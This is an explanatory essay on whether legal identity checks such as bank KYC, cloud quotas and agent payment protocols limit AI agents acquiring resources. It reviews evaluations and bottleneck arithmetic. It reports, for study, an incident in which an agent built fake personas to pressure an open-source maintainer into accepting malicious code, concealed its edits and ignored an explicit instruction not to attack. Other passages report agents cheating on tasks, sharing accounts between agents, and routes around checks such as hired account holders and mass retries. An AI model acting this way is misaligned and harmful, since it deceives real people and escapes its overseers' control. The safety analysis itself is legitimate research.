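# Will legal identity checks keep limiting what AI agents can acquire?

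## What identity checks ask for, and how AI agents have fared against them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software, accounts and online services. Nearly all agents run on accounts that a person or company has opened and pays for. Researchers who study the loss of human control over AI have asked whether an agent could operate without such a sponsor. This would require resource acquisition, which means obtaining money, computing power or accounts that the agent could keep using. The researchers often point to a legal obstacle. A bank, a card issuer or a cloud provider negotiating a large contract wants to know which person or company it is dealing with, and an AI agent is neither.

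Legal identity is the status by which the law recognises a particular person or company as a holder of rights and duties. A person normally gains it when the state registers their birth, and can later prove it with a passport or identity card. A company gains it by entering a public register. No major legal system gives this status to AI systems, so an agent cannot own the money in an account, sign a contract in its own name or be liable for a debt. Any account it uses legally belongs to someone else or is in the name of someone who does not exist. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI systems could pay for their own operation, concludes that agents have great difficulty getting access to ordinary banking without the identity of a natural person.

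Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have often assumed that an AI agent acting alone would get stuck at a legal identity check. Whether they can keep assuming this depends on what the checks establish, which resources require them, and how agents have fared against them.

### How a firm establishes who its customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and similar firms to establish who their customers are, both before and during the relationship. Governments impose these rules to hinder money laundering and terrorist financing, and most governments follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. The rules were designed to stop criminals who hide behind false names and shell companies, and they restrict AI agents only as a side effect.

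The central part of the duty is identity proofing, which links an applicant to a real, unique person through documents, records and usually a face comparison. Suppose someone applies for a bank account on a smartphone. The bank first collects a name, a date of birth, an address and often a national identification or tax number, which together must identify one person. It then asks for and validates evidence, usually a passport, a driving licence or an identity card. Software checks a photograph of the document for signs of alteration and compares the printed data with the machine-readable lines. If the document contains a chip, the phone can read it and verify the issuing state's digital signature, which is much harder to forge than print. Some banks also compare the details with a government register or a credit bureau's files.

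A genuine document proves only that the person named in it exists. To link the applicant to that person, the bank takes a photo or short video of the applicant's face, and software scores how closely it resembles the portrait in the document. A score above a set threshold counts as a match, and a human reviewer may check doubtful cases. The bank also runs a liveness check, which tests whether a face presented remotely belongs to a person present at that moment, to exclude photographs, recordings and synthetic images. Some versions require the applicant to move, while others only analyse the image. All these steps produce errors, and forged or borrowed evidence sometimes gets through.

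Next the bank screens the applicant's name against sanctions lists, lists of people in prominent public office and records of known fraud. A company applicant has to supply its registration papers and name its beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it, and the bank checks those people too. Once the account is open, the bank watches for transactions that do not fit what the customer has told it, asks for new evidence when something changes, and can freeze the account or report it to the authorities.

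An agent that applied openly as itself would fail as soon as the bank asked for a document. It has no passport, no entry in a civil register and no face. An agent that gets through is either using an identity that a person or company has agreed to lend it, or using evidence that is false or belongs to someone who never agreed to its use. Monitoring by the bank is a further obstacle, because an agent acquiring resources needs an account it can keep using. An account that the bank closes after three weeks is of limited value.

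### Where the checks sit

Qu and colleagues gave a simple condition for an agent that lives without a sponsor. Over some period, its expected revenue has to cover its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue. The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of rented computers and storage, of transaction fees, and of failed attempts. Identity checks affect both sides. If revenue arrives as ordinary money, the receiving account has an identified holder. Renting computers requires a provider that accepts the agent as a customer. Qu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that breaks even still depends on one particular host or identity-gated account, and whoever controls that can switch the agent off, however much money it has.

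The strictest identity checks are the ones required by law. Banks must carry them out, and so must debit and credit card issuers, which are banks or firms working with banks. In most large economies, so must cryptocurrency exchanges that convert coins into ordinary money. An online shop or hosting company that accepts a card usually knows little about the buyer and relies on the card issuer to have identified the holder.

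Other firms check identity mainly for their own commercial reasons. A freelance platform typically lets a newcomer register with an email address, then asks for identity documents before the newcomer can take on work or withdraw earnings. The earnings go to a bank or payment account that required its own identity check. Cloud providers ask for more as orders get larger. A small account often needs an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Someone who wants many of the scarce processors that run large AI models has to request a higher quota, and a large contract usually involves sales staff, a credit check and company papers. These checks mainly protect the provider against unpaid bills and abuse of its machines, so it can relax or tighten them when its commercial interests change, which a bank cannot do with checks the law requires.

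Many other services require only an email address or a phone number, including most email services, social media, code-hosting sites and many services that sell access to AI models. (In many countries, SIM card buyers have to show identification, so a phone number can lead indirectly to a legal identity.) A cryptocurrency wallet requires even less. Whoever has the cryptographic key controls the funds, and no one has to approve the holder. Qu and colleagues named two services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and described cloud services that accept it as emerging. An agent could therefore pay some of the costs on the right-hand side of the inequality without using a bank.

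### Tests of agents, from 2023 to 2026

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how far agents could get towards what the researchers called autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability could make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and change its approach when something fails. The researchers belonged to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

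The agents often failed to register for accounts with services such as email providers, so the researchers, who also wanted to observe other abilities, supplied login details for most tasks. They gave the agent an Amazon cloud account for setting up a language model on a rented server, and an email account and a debit card for an exercise in which it had to obtain the password of a student who had consented to take part. During that exercise the agent tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies. A security check deterred it at the first, and at the second it kept clicking on the wrong part of the page. In a different run, a human overseer ended a browsing session that had met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. One agent, asked to make a phone call, reasoned that as a language model it could not create accounts, and the evaluators deleted that thought so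 that it would carry on.

Kinniment and colleagues did not test whether agents could pass legal identity checks. The 2023 agents got stuck at sign-up pages that required very little, and when a task needed something tied to a verified person, such as a debit card, the evaluators supplied it. GPT-4 and the 2023 version of Claude are now several generations old, so the study is of historical interest. It does show how evaluators came to leave identity out of agent testing. They had good reasons to supply the accounts, since they could learn nothing about how an agent would handle the rest of a task if it failed on the first page.

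The most substantial public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes results from RepliBench, AISI's set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The skills AISI named include passing the know-your-customer checks required by financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The published trend covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

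The 11 evaluations cover four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. AISI found that the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later stages of copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them.

The models scored highest at the stages where a bank or a cloud provider would ask for identification, but this does not establish that they can pass identity checks. AISI simplified the tasks and warned that success on them does not guarantee success at the corresponding actions in the real world. It also gave no separate score for the know-your-customer task. The published figures do not show whether that task is among the 11, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.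 Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model passed an identity check or scored well on money and computing power by completing the other steps competently.

Evaluators also have trouble making such a task realistic. A mock check can measure whether a model fills in forms correctly and offers plausible evidence, but it cannot easily reproduce a query to a real population register or six months of transaction monitoring. Testing false identities on a real bank would risk breaking the law. A high score on a simulated check would therefore be weaker evidence of real-world ability than a high score on, say, a programming task, where the test and the real work are nearly the same.

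AISI's other reservation was that, to replicate in the real world, a system would have to complete several actions in a row without being detected. If each of four independent steps succeeded 60% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). This is only an illustration, since real steps are neither equally hard nor independent and an agent can often try again, but it shows how AISI could report scores above 60% and still consider success in real conditions unlikely. AISI's judgement covered models released up to October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

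No public evaluation appears to give a success rate for identity proofing by itself, so evaluators who rely on the identity step are relying on an argument about how the checks work, with very little measurement to support it. Some of the most prominent evaluation work of 2026 studied a different problem. METR's May 2026 report, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discussed at length, concerned rogue deployments inside AI companies, meaning agents that run on a developer's own machines without its permission. Such an agent would use computers that its developer already owns or rents, so no bank or cloud provider would ask who it was. METR also found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, sometimes flagrantly.

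### The invented personas of July 2026

The best-documented case of an agent using false identities in the real world happened by accident. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To compare two of these networks, AISI ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cybersecurity behaviour. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of the test systems, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour.

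In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned behaviour, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run was about 3% of that model's 35. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

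In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI explained the deception as a by-product of pursuing a hard task.

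The maintainer refused the code, in large part because of a warning from an outsider, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which drew on Reuters reporting. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, told the maintainer that the change contained malware, and the agent then used another of its fake accounts to try to discredit the warning. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided thanks to human vigilance.

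Researchers disagree about how much the episode reveals about agents in general. The conditions were unusual, since the filters were off, the instructions did not rule out social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to finish the task as intended. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute played down the episode: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen routes that their operators had not authorised. The disagreement matters less for the narrower question of what agents can do with identities, because whatever the cause, the model came up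 with the idea of using several personas against a real person and kept them up at the same time.

In its reasoning, the model often stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. To test how far this explained its conduct, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI without internet access, starting just before the malicious submission. They edited the summary of past work that the model relies on to continue a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real human maintainer with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted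 an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested showed some gap of this kind between answers and behaviour, although for three of them the gap was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Many sign-up forms use the simplest identity check, a declaration by applicants that they are human or acting on their own behalf. In these experiments, a model's reply to a direct question was a poor guide to what it did in the middle of a task, so a service that relies on a ticked box should expect little protection from it.

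### Why an invented persona is not a legal identity

The agent's fake accounts were on GitHub, a code-sharing site where newcomers can register with an email address. The Record reported that the agent got past bot detection at sign-up. Bot detection is meant to distinguish people from programs. Only identity proofing, which is meant to establish who the applicant is, leads to someone a court could hold liable.

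If the agent had tried to open a bank account as one of its personas, it could have filled in the application form, since a language model can easily supply a name, a date of birth and an address. But the persona is not a real person, so there is no genuine document to validate, no official portrait to compare and no living face to show the camera. To go further, the agent would have needed forged evidence or a real person's identity, and AISI described neither in its account of the July runs.

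The personas also worked in a way that legal identity is meant to prevent. They were useful because there were several of them, and several apparent strangers endorsing a piece of code are more persuasive than one. A person has only one legal identity, and a bank that checks its customers' identities properly can notice when the same applicant returns under a second name. GitHub could delete the accounts, but it could not hold their supposed owners responsible by suing them. AISI, which had a legal identity and had been running the agents, notified GitHub, helped to remove what the agents had left behind and contacted the people affected.

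Still, such accounts are resources. During the same exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. An account that isn't linked to a legal person passes easily between agents because the service never identified who opened it and so has nothing to compare a new user with. A bank that monitors its customers has at least some chance of noticing that an account has changed hands.

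## When an identity check is a bottleneck and when it is only an obstacle

A bank that turns an agent away has stopped one application. The agent may still be able to try other banks or get paid without one. It might also have failed anyway because it could not earn enough to cover its costs. Whether identity checks hold agents back therefore depends on the whole sequence of steps an agent has to complete, which simple arithmetic can help work out. The probabilities, prices and survival rates in the worked examples are illustrative. No one appears to have measured the real ones.

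### What makes a step the bottleneck

A route is a complete sequence of steps by which an agent could obtain a resource. Suppose a route to rented computing power has three steps: passing an identity check, earning enough money, and keeping a model running on the rented machines. The agent must succeed at every step, so its chance of completing the route is the product of its chances at each step. If those chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its chance of completing the route is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08.

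The bottleneck is the step whose removal would most raise the chance of completing the whole route. We can find it by setting each step's chance of success to 1 in turn and multiplying all the chances again. The table shows the results for the example above and for a second case in which the agent has become better at passing the identity check.

| Step | Chance, case A | Route without this step | Chance, case B | Route without this step |
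|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Earning money | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Running the model | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Whole route | 0.08 | | 0.24 | |

In case A the identity check is the bottleneck, since removing it makes the agent five times as likely to succeed. In case B the identity check still stops 40% of attempts, but the bottleneck is earning.

Reliability engineers use the same measure. *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Prediction of Wireless Mobile Communications* (2018) defines a component's "improvement potential" as how much the system's chance of working would rise if a perfect component replaced it. When every step has to succeed, the step least likely to succeed always has the largest improvement potential. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) illustrates this with a chain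 of three parts that work with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. A small improvement to the 0.95 part raises the chain's chance of working more than the same improvement to either of the others.

The chances can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, provided that each chance assumes success at the earlier steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models AI-assisted cyberattacks this way, using experts' estimates of how likely an attacker is to complete each step after completing the previous one. This condition matters for identity checks because an agent capable enough to get past a bank's check is probably also better than most at earning money. Multiplying the average agent's scores at the two steps would therefore understate the danger from the best agents. Passing the check can also make earning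 easier, because an agent with a verified account can take on work that an unverified one cannot. In that case, removing the identity check would raise the chance of success at the earning step too.

Any step that can fail is an obstacle, including the 0.8 step in the table. Delays and costs don't necessarily lower the chance of success. A manual review that takes two weeks and ends in approval is only a delay. But an agent that has $300 and spends $50 a day would run out of money after six days, so it would fail at this step.

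Some evaluators use "bottleneck" more loosely. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), defines it as "an attack stage presenting significant hurdles for the attacker". The study judges hurdles by time, effort, knowledge and how easily an attacker can repeat the stage against many targets. This definition suits a search for stages that AI could make much easier, and it captures delays and effort that a probability alone leaves out. Under it, an identity check that stops 40% of attempts might well be a bottleneck. But evaluators who rely on the check also need to know whether the agent could have completed the route without it, and the definition doesn't settle that.

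Two trials offer some evidence of how well agents earn money when people supply everything else. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven leading models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing, while running them cost about $2,800 and they spent $360 on real transactions. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and the company voided the invoices. An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, gave that model a live iPhone app, a checking account and a virtual card. After 24 hours it had brought in no new revenue, and its funds had fallen from $350 to $250.50.

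If the chance of success at the earning step were 0.05, with the other figures as in case A, the whole route would succeed 0.8% of the time. Removing the identity check would raise this to 4%, while removing the earning step instead would raise it to 16%. These trials suggest that identity was not the bottleneck for agents trying to support themselves by running a business in 2026. They are weak evidence, since few human founders would earn much in three days either. If agents learn to earn, identity will become the bottleneck again, even if banks don't change their procedures.

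### Several routes and many attempts

An agent usually has more than one route, and it needs only one to work. Suppose it has three, with independent chances of success of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.532, so the chance that at least one works is 0.468. Closing the route least likely to work lowers this only to 0.44, while closing the most likely one lowers it to 0.24. Szajowski and Średnicka found the corresponding result for machines with backup parts, where the most reliable part matters most.

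Suppose that the 0.05 route runs through a bank and that its identity check is the 0.2 step. Making that check perfect would hardly affect the agent's overall chance of success, because the check already stops most attempts and the agent has better routes. Abolishing it would matter more, raising the route's chance of success to 0.25 and the chance that at least one route succeeds to 0.58. An evaluator can therefore have good reason to worry when a strong check gets weaker but little reason to be reassured when it gets stronger.

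Agents can also apply repeatedly. If each application independently has a 0.02 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. A person might give up after a few refusals, but software can keep applying as long as each attempt takes little time or money. Murray and colleagues treat the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds as separate factors in their risk models.

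The figure of 0.87 assumes that attempts are independent, but real applications are not. Banks and identity-checking firms share records of suspected fraud. If the first few refusals put an applicant's details on a shared blacklist, so that only five attempts receive a fresh decision, the chance of at least one success falls to about 0.10. The 2% could also mean two different things. If each attempt has its own 2% chance of success, repetition helps a great deal. But if there is a 2% chance that the agent's approach works at all, repetition doesn't help. When the approach doesn't work, the hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first, so the overall chance stays at 0.02. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to the cyberattack models, warns more generally that some common methods of adding up risks need strong assumptions of independence and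 that others handle shared causes badly.

Blacklists work only if firms can recognise something that the agent's attempts have in common. An agent that has to reuse a face, a document or a device is easier to recognise than one that can change all three. An evaluator therefore can't predict much about a hundred attempts from the success rate for one without also knowing how much information firms share.

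### Opening an account and keeping it

An agent that passes an identity check can still lose the account later. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of opening a bank account, and the account, once open, has a 0.8 chance of surviving the bank's monitoring each month. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.8^12, or about 0.07, so the agent's chance of both opening the account and still having it a year later is about 0.014. In this case, keeping the account is the bottleneck. If monitoring is laxer and the monthly chance is 0.95, an open account has a 0.54 chance of lasting the year, and the initial check is the bottleneck.

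A bank with good enough monitoring could therefore deny agents a lasting account even if its identity checks at account opening became less effective. Strict checks at opening would achieve little if the bank never reviewed the account afterwards. Freezing an account matters as much as closing it, because the agent loses the use of its money at once, even if the formal decision to close the account takes months.

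*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, proposes dividing these duties. The person or company that deploys an agent would complete a know-your-customer check at the start and tie its legal identity to the agent's identifier. The operator of the payment infrastructure would then monitor the transactions. The survey proposes this because existing rules assume a human account holder and leave it unclear whether the "customer" is the agent's deployer or the company that supplies the model.

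Monitoring is also harder when the user is an agent. A person who proved their identity in January is the same person in June, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that an agent may by then have changed its tools, its model provider and the parties it deals with. Banks normally treat a sudden change in behaviour as a sign that someone has taken over an account, but with an agent it might reflect only a software update. If agents become common among honest customers, banks may have to tolerate more unusual behaviour, which would make it easier for a dishonest agent to keep an account.

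### What it means for the barrier to be durable

Whether the identity barrier is durable depends on the period, the type of check and the amount of resources considered. For a given combination of these, the barrier is durable if identity remains the bottleneck even as agents get better at the other steps. A route's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so it can't exceed the chance of passing the identity check. If an agent has a 0.2 chance of passing that check, counting all its retries, the whole route has at most a 0.2 chance of success, however good the agent becomes at everything else. If the chance of passing rises to 0.6, the limit on the whole route also rises to 0.6.

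How long identity checks need to hold depends on how a developer releases its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so it may only need the checks to hold until the next evaluation, perhaps a few months away. A developer that relies on identity checks when it publishes a model's weights needs them to hold for as long as anyone can run the model, because nobody can recall published weights. The type of check also matters. An email confirmation, a photographed passport with a face comparison and a contract negotiated with sales staff are very different checks, and one could fail years before another.

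The amount of resources matters just as much. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, running one processor all month costs about $1,460. Many freelancers spend that much on equipment and software, and a payment of that size attracts little attention. Running 5,000 processors costs about $7.3 million a month. A customer spending that much faces the closer scrutiny given to large contracts, and its bank is likely to examine the payments. An agent that wants one small account needs only one of many attempts to succeed, but to get thousands of processors it needs either a customer that withstands close scrutiny for months or many small accounts that all stay open at once. An identity check could therefore completely fail to stop agents from opening small accounts and still be the bottleneck for large contracts.

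### Accounts that belong to someone else

The definition must also cover agents that use accounts in a real person's name. In the simplest case, an agent works through its owner's account with permission, as the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials did. The owner has already passed the identity check, so the agent's chance of getting past it on this route is 1, and the check cannot be the bottleneck. The check has still worked, because it correctly identified the account holder. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, the owner remains legally accountable for what the agent does. The limit on the agent is the owner's ability to take the account away. If the agent starts spending against the owner's wishes, an identity check gives no protection, because the bank sees the right customer with the right credentials.

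An agent whose owner has stopped watching is harder to classify. In one small public example, Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a person opened the accounts that an AI cannot legally open, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back, leaving the agent with $100 and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. On the second day it had earned nothing. That owner could presumably return, but Qu and colleagues were concerned with owners who lose interest or control altogether. They objected that legal liability deters misuse only while some identifiable person remains accountable.

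When an owner stops watching an agent, the owner still legally owns the account and owes its debts. In practice, the original identity check does not stop the agent from using the account, but the bank may later ask for something only the owner can provide, such as a new document or a fresh face comparison. If nobody responds, the bank will usually restrict the account. How long an unattended agent can keep using the account therefore depends on how often the bank asks, and it would be a long time at a bank that reviews low-risk customers every few years.

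An agent could also pay someone to hold an account for it. Qu and colleagues noted that online platforms already let agents hire people for physical tasks. A hired account holder has a genuine document and a living face, so they would pass even a perfect face comparison. The identity check then becomes partly a matter of paying a fee, but the agent could still fail to find someone willing to take legal responsibility for transactions they do not control. That person can keep the money, go to the police or lose the account through other dealings, and an agent cannot easily take them to court. Whether identity is still the bottleneck depends on how rare and how reliable such people are. If they are plentiful, the check is only an expense. The agent also needs money to pay the first account holder, so it may have to earn some before it can hire anyone.

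### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels in the path from an ordinary agent to a "self-sovereign agent", their term for one that sustains itself without human involvement. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials. Nearly all current agents are at this level.

An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and meets the break-even condition. Qu and colleagues thought it enough for the agent to be profitable in a narrow line of work or in intermittent bursts, and they mentioned a developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. A Level 2 agent still depends on a host or identity-gated account, which they call its choke point. An identity check can be a choke point, where someone can shut down an agent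 that has already succeeded. It can also be the bottleneck, which is the step most responsible for an agent's failure to acquire resources.

A Level 3 agent escapes the choke point by setting up copies of itself on new machines, and it persists if it starts copies faster than others shut them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

At Level 4, the agent can also revise its own code and strategy when platforms change their defences, and its developer no longer has to be involved.

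The condition for Level 3 shows why opening accounts and keeping them open have to be considered together. An agent that makes 100 independent applications a month, each with a 2% chance of success, opens two accounts a month on average. If a typical account lasts five months, the agent will eventually have about ten open at any time. If weaker monitoring lets a typical account last 20 months, it will have about 40, even though the initial check is the same.

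Qu and colleagues responded to the objection that cloud providers, platforms and governments can prevent such agents by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". The arithmetic of retries supports them, since if a check lets through one application in 50, repeated attempts will eventually produce some successes. But prevalence is often what matters. Authorities would need to respond very differently to 10,000 small accounts than to ten, so an identity check that keeps the number at ten is valuable.

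### Is paying for computing power easier to block than crime?

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated online whether an escaped AI system could support itself. One participant thought it would be hard to stop an agent from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending that money on computing power. The participant argued that such an agent would become more visible the more it did, and that an agent spending large sums would have to deceive law enforcement as well as its suppliers.

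An opponent replied that many powerful processors around the world are privately owned, and that many firms rent them out with hardly any identity check. If some governments imposed strict controls, other countries might adopt laxer ones, perhaps to attract AI talent. The agent could also operate as many small, separate groups, so that finding one would not expose the others. Another participant reported renting three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, in the previous week without any identity check. If the renter paid with an ordinary card, however, the card issuer had already identified them, which makes the anecdote weaker evidence than it seems.

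The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because they had different amounts in mind. The opponent did not expect escaped systems to obtain even 5% of the world's processors and thought governments could shut them out of most of the supply, but argued that it might be difficult to shut them down completely. In a rough calculation from the same debate, a very large model of about ten terabytes was spread over 20 eight-processor servers, which an ordinary data-centre network would probably be just fast enough to connect. Those 160 processors would cost about $234,000 a month at the $2 price assumed earlier. That is far less than the largest cloud contracts but well above what a customer can usually rent with just an email address and a card. Smaller models need much less, and some run on a home computer.

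The participant who wanted to block purchases had a sound point about where to intervene. An agent may have many ways to get money, but if it has to rent its processors, it must complete that step whichever way it uses. In the earlier example, the three routes together give the agent a 0.468 chance of getting money. If it then has a 0.8 chance of renting processors, its overall chance is 0.468 × 0.8, or about 0.37. Lowering the chance of renting processors to 0.2 reduces the overall chance to about 0.09, a much larger reduction than closing any one source of money would achieve.

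The argument assumes that the agent pays. Critics in later discussions thought an escaped agent would be more likely to steal computing power than buy it, and breaking into a machine involves no identity check. Others doubted that it could earn enough honestly to pay. They expected companies to sell the same services using the same kinds of model, and to compete until prices barely covered the cost of computing. That would leave little for an agent that had to hide and pay more for its processors. If they are right, earning money lawfully would remain the bottleneck even for very capable agents, and identity checks would matter mainly for agents that had got their money by fraud.

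## Payment systems that let agents spend under a person's authority

Many people give an agent the card number or password for an account they opened themselves. The agent then avoids the identity check and can do nearly anything its owner could do with the account. Since 2025, payment companies and AI developers have published protocols for agentic commerce, their term for purchases that AI agents make or help to make. These protocols are shared rules for the messages that agents, shops and banks exchange, and they let a person instead give an agent a limited permission that others can verify. If the protocols catch on, many more agents will have money to spend without going through an identity check.

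### One purchase from start to finish

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 when sales open in the middle of the night. The bank that issued the customer's payment card had to verify the customer's identity, and nobody repeats that check during the purchase.

The agent first drafts the permissions it is requesting, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what means. AP2's *Agent Authorization* rules require the customer to see and approve the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary, predictable software rather than a language model. The approved mandates carry a digital signature, so any later change can be detected. They also name the agent's cryptographic key,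 so another agent that obtained them could not use them.

At this stage the mandates are "open", meaning they set limits without referring to a particular purchase. *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco, says the limits can cover total budget, permitted sellers, price range, dates and repeat purchases. The main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent enough time for its task. A sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour.

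When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the ticket shop sends back a signed statement of the contents and price. The agent then uses its key to sign a "closed" version of each mandate, tied to that exact basket. It sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, a firm such as a bank or wallet company that supplies the customer's payment details. If the provider confirms that the purchase is within the customer's limits, it releases a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set bounds.

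The shop receives the token and the checkout mandate, verifies the signatures, confirms that the basket is the one it offered and checks each limit. If it does not recognise a limit, it has to treat that limit as broken. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token is meant for this purchase. The bank that issued the card then approves or refuses the payment as it would any other, checking the available funds and looking for signs of fraud.

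Finally, the shop and the processor return signed receipts. The receipts and mandates together show what the customer permitted, what the agent agreed to buy and what the shop accepted, so they can serve as evidence in a dispute. AP2's designers left the rules for resolving disputes to others.

The payment does not need to reveal the customer's legal name to the shop. In one worked example in the documentation, the shop receives three facts from the customer's credential: the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier. The issuing bank, which ran the original check, can connect these to a legal person.

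Customers who are present can instead approve the finished basket. In version 0.2, Google added support for purchases made while the customer is absent. It released that version as it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for login standards that replace passwords.

### What each system proves

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, described the two as complementary. AP2 sets out how a customer's permission is expressed and passed on, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that banks, card networks and shops can check independently.

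Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links up to three signed credentials. In the first, according to the *Verifiable Intent* documentation, the credential provider ties an email address and the last four digits of a card to a key on the customer's device for about a year. The customer uses that key to sign the second, which contains the agent's limits. If the agent is acting alone, it signs the third when it makes the purchase. According to a summary on the Legal Context Protocol site, the customer's permission lasts about 15 minutes when the customer is present and between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent acts alone.

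How much AP2 proves about the person depends on who vouches for the approval. In one version, the customer has a digital credential from an independent issuer that the shop trusts. In the other, the customer needs no credential, and the shop trusts the company that provides the agent to have obtained the customer's consent. The card is then the only link to a legal identity. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles in a purchase, and the checks are then less independent than they look.

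Shops have spent decades blocking software that poses as a customer, and a customer's genuine agent can trigger the same defences. Visa designed its Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, to address this problem. In *From bot to buyer* (2025), Forestell, Visa's product chief, reported that malicious bots had initiated 25% more transactions over six months, and 40% more in the United States. He wrote that the protocol lets a shop confirm an agent's identity and origin, recognise the customer behind it and receive a payment token. Visa has since added a directory of agents and an "Agent Score" for sellers (Visa, *Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). In November it released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

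Mastercard Agent Pay registers and authenticates agents before any transaction, according to a Digital Commerce 360 report from when Mastercard launched its framework for merchants. Mastercard has said it will build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, which would add a signed record of the customer's limits.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects a chat assistant to a shop's checkout. The customer confirms the purchase in the chat, and Stripe supplies a token that works for one seller up to a set amount. The market research firm Forrester noted that Microsoft's Copilot Checkout uses the same protocol and token.

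| System | The person | The agent | The permission |
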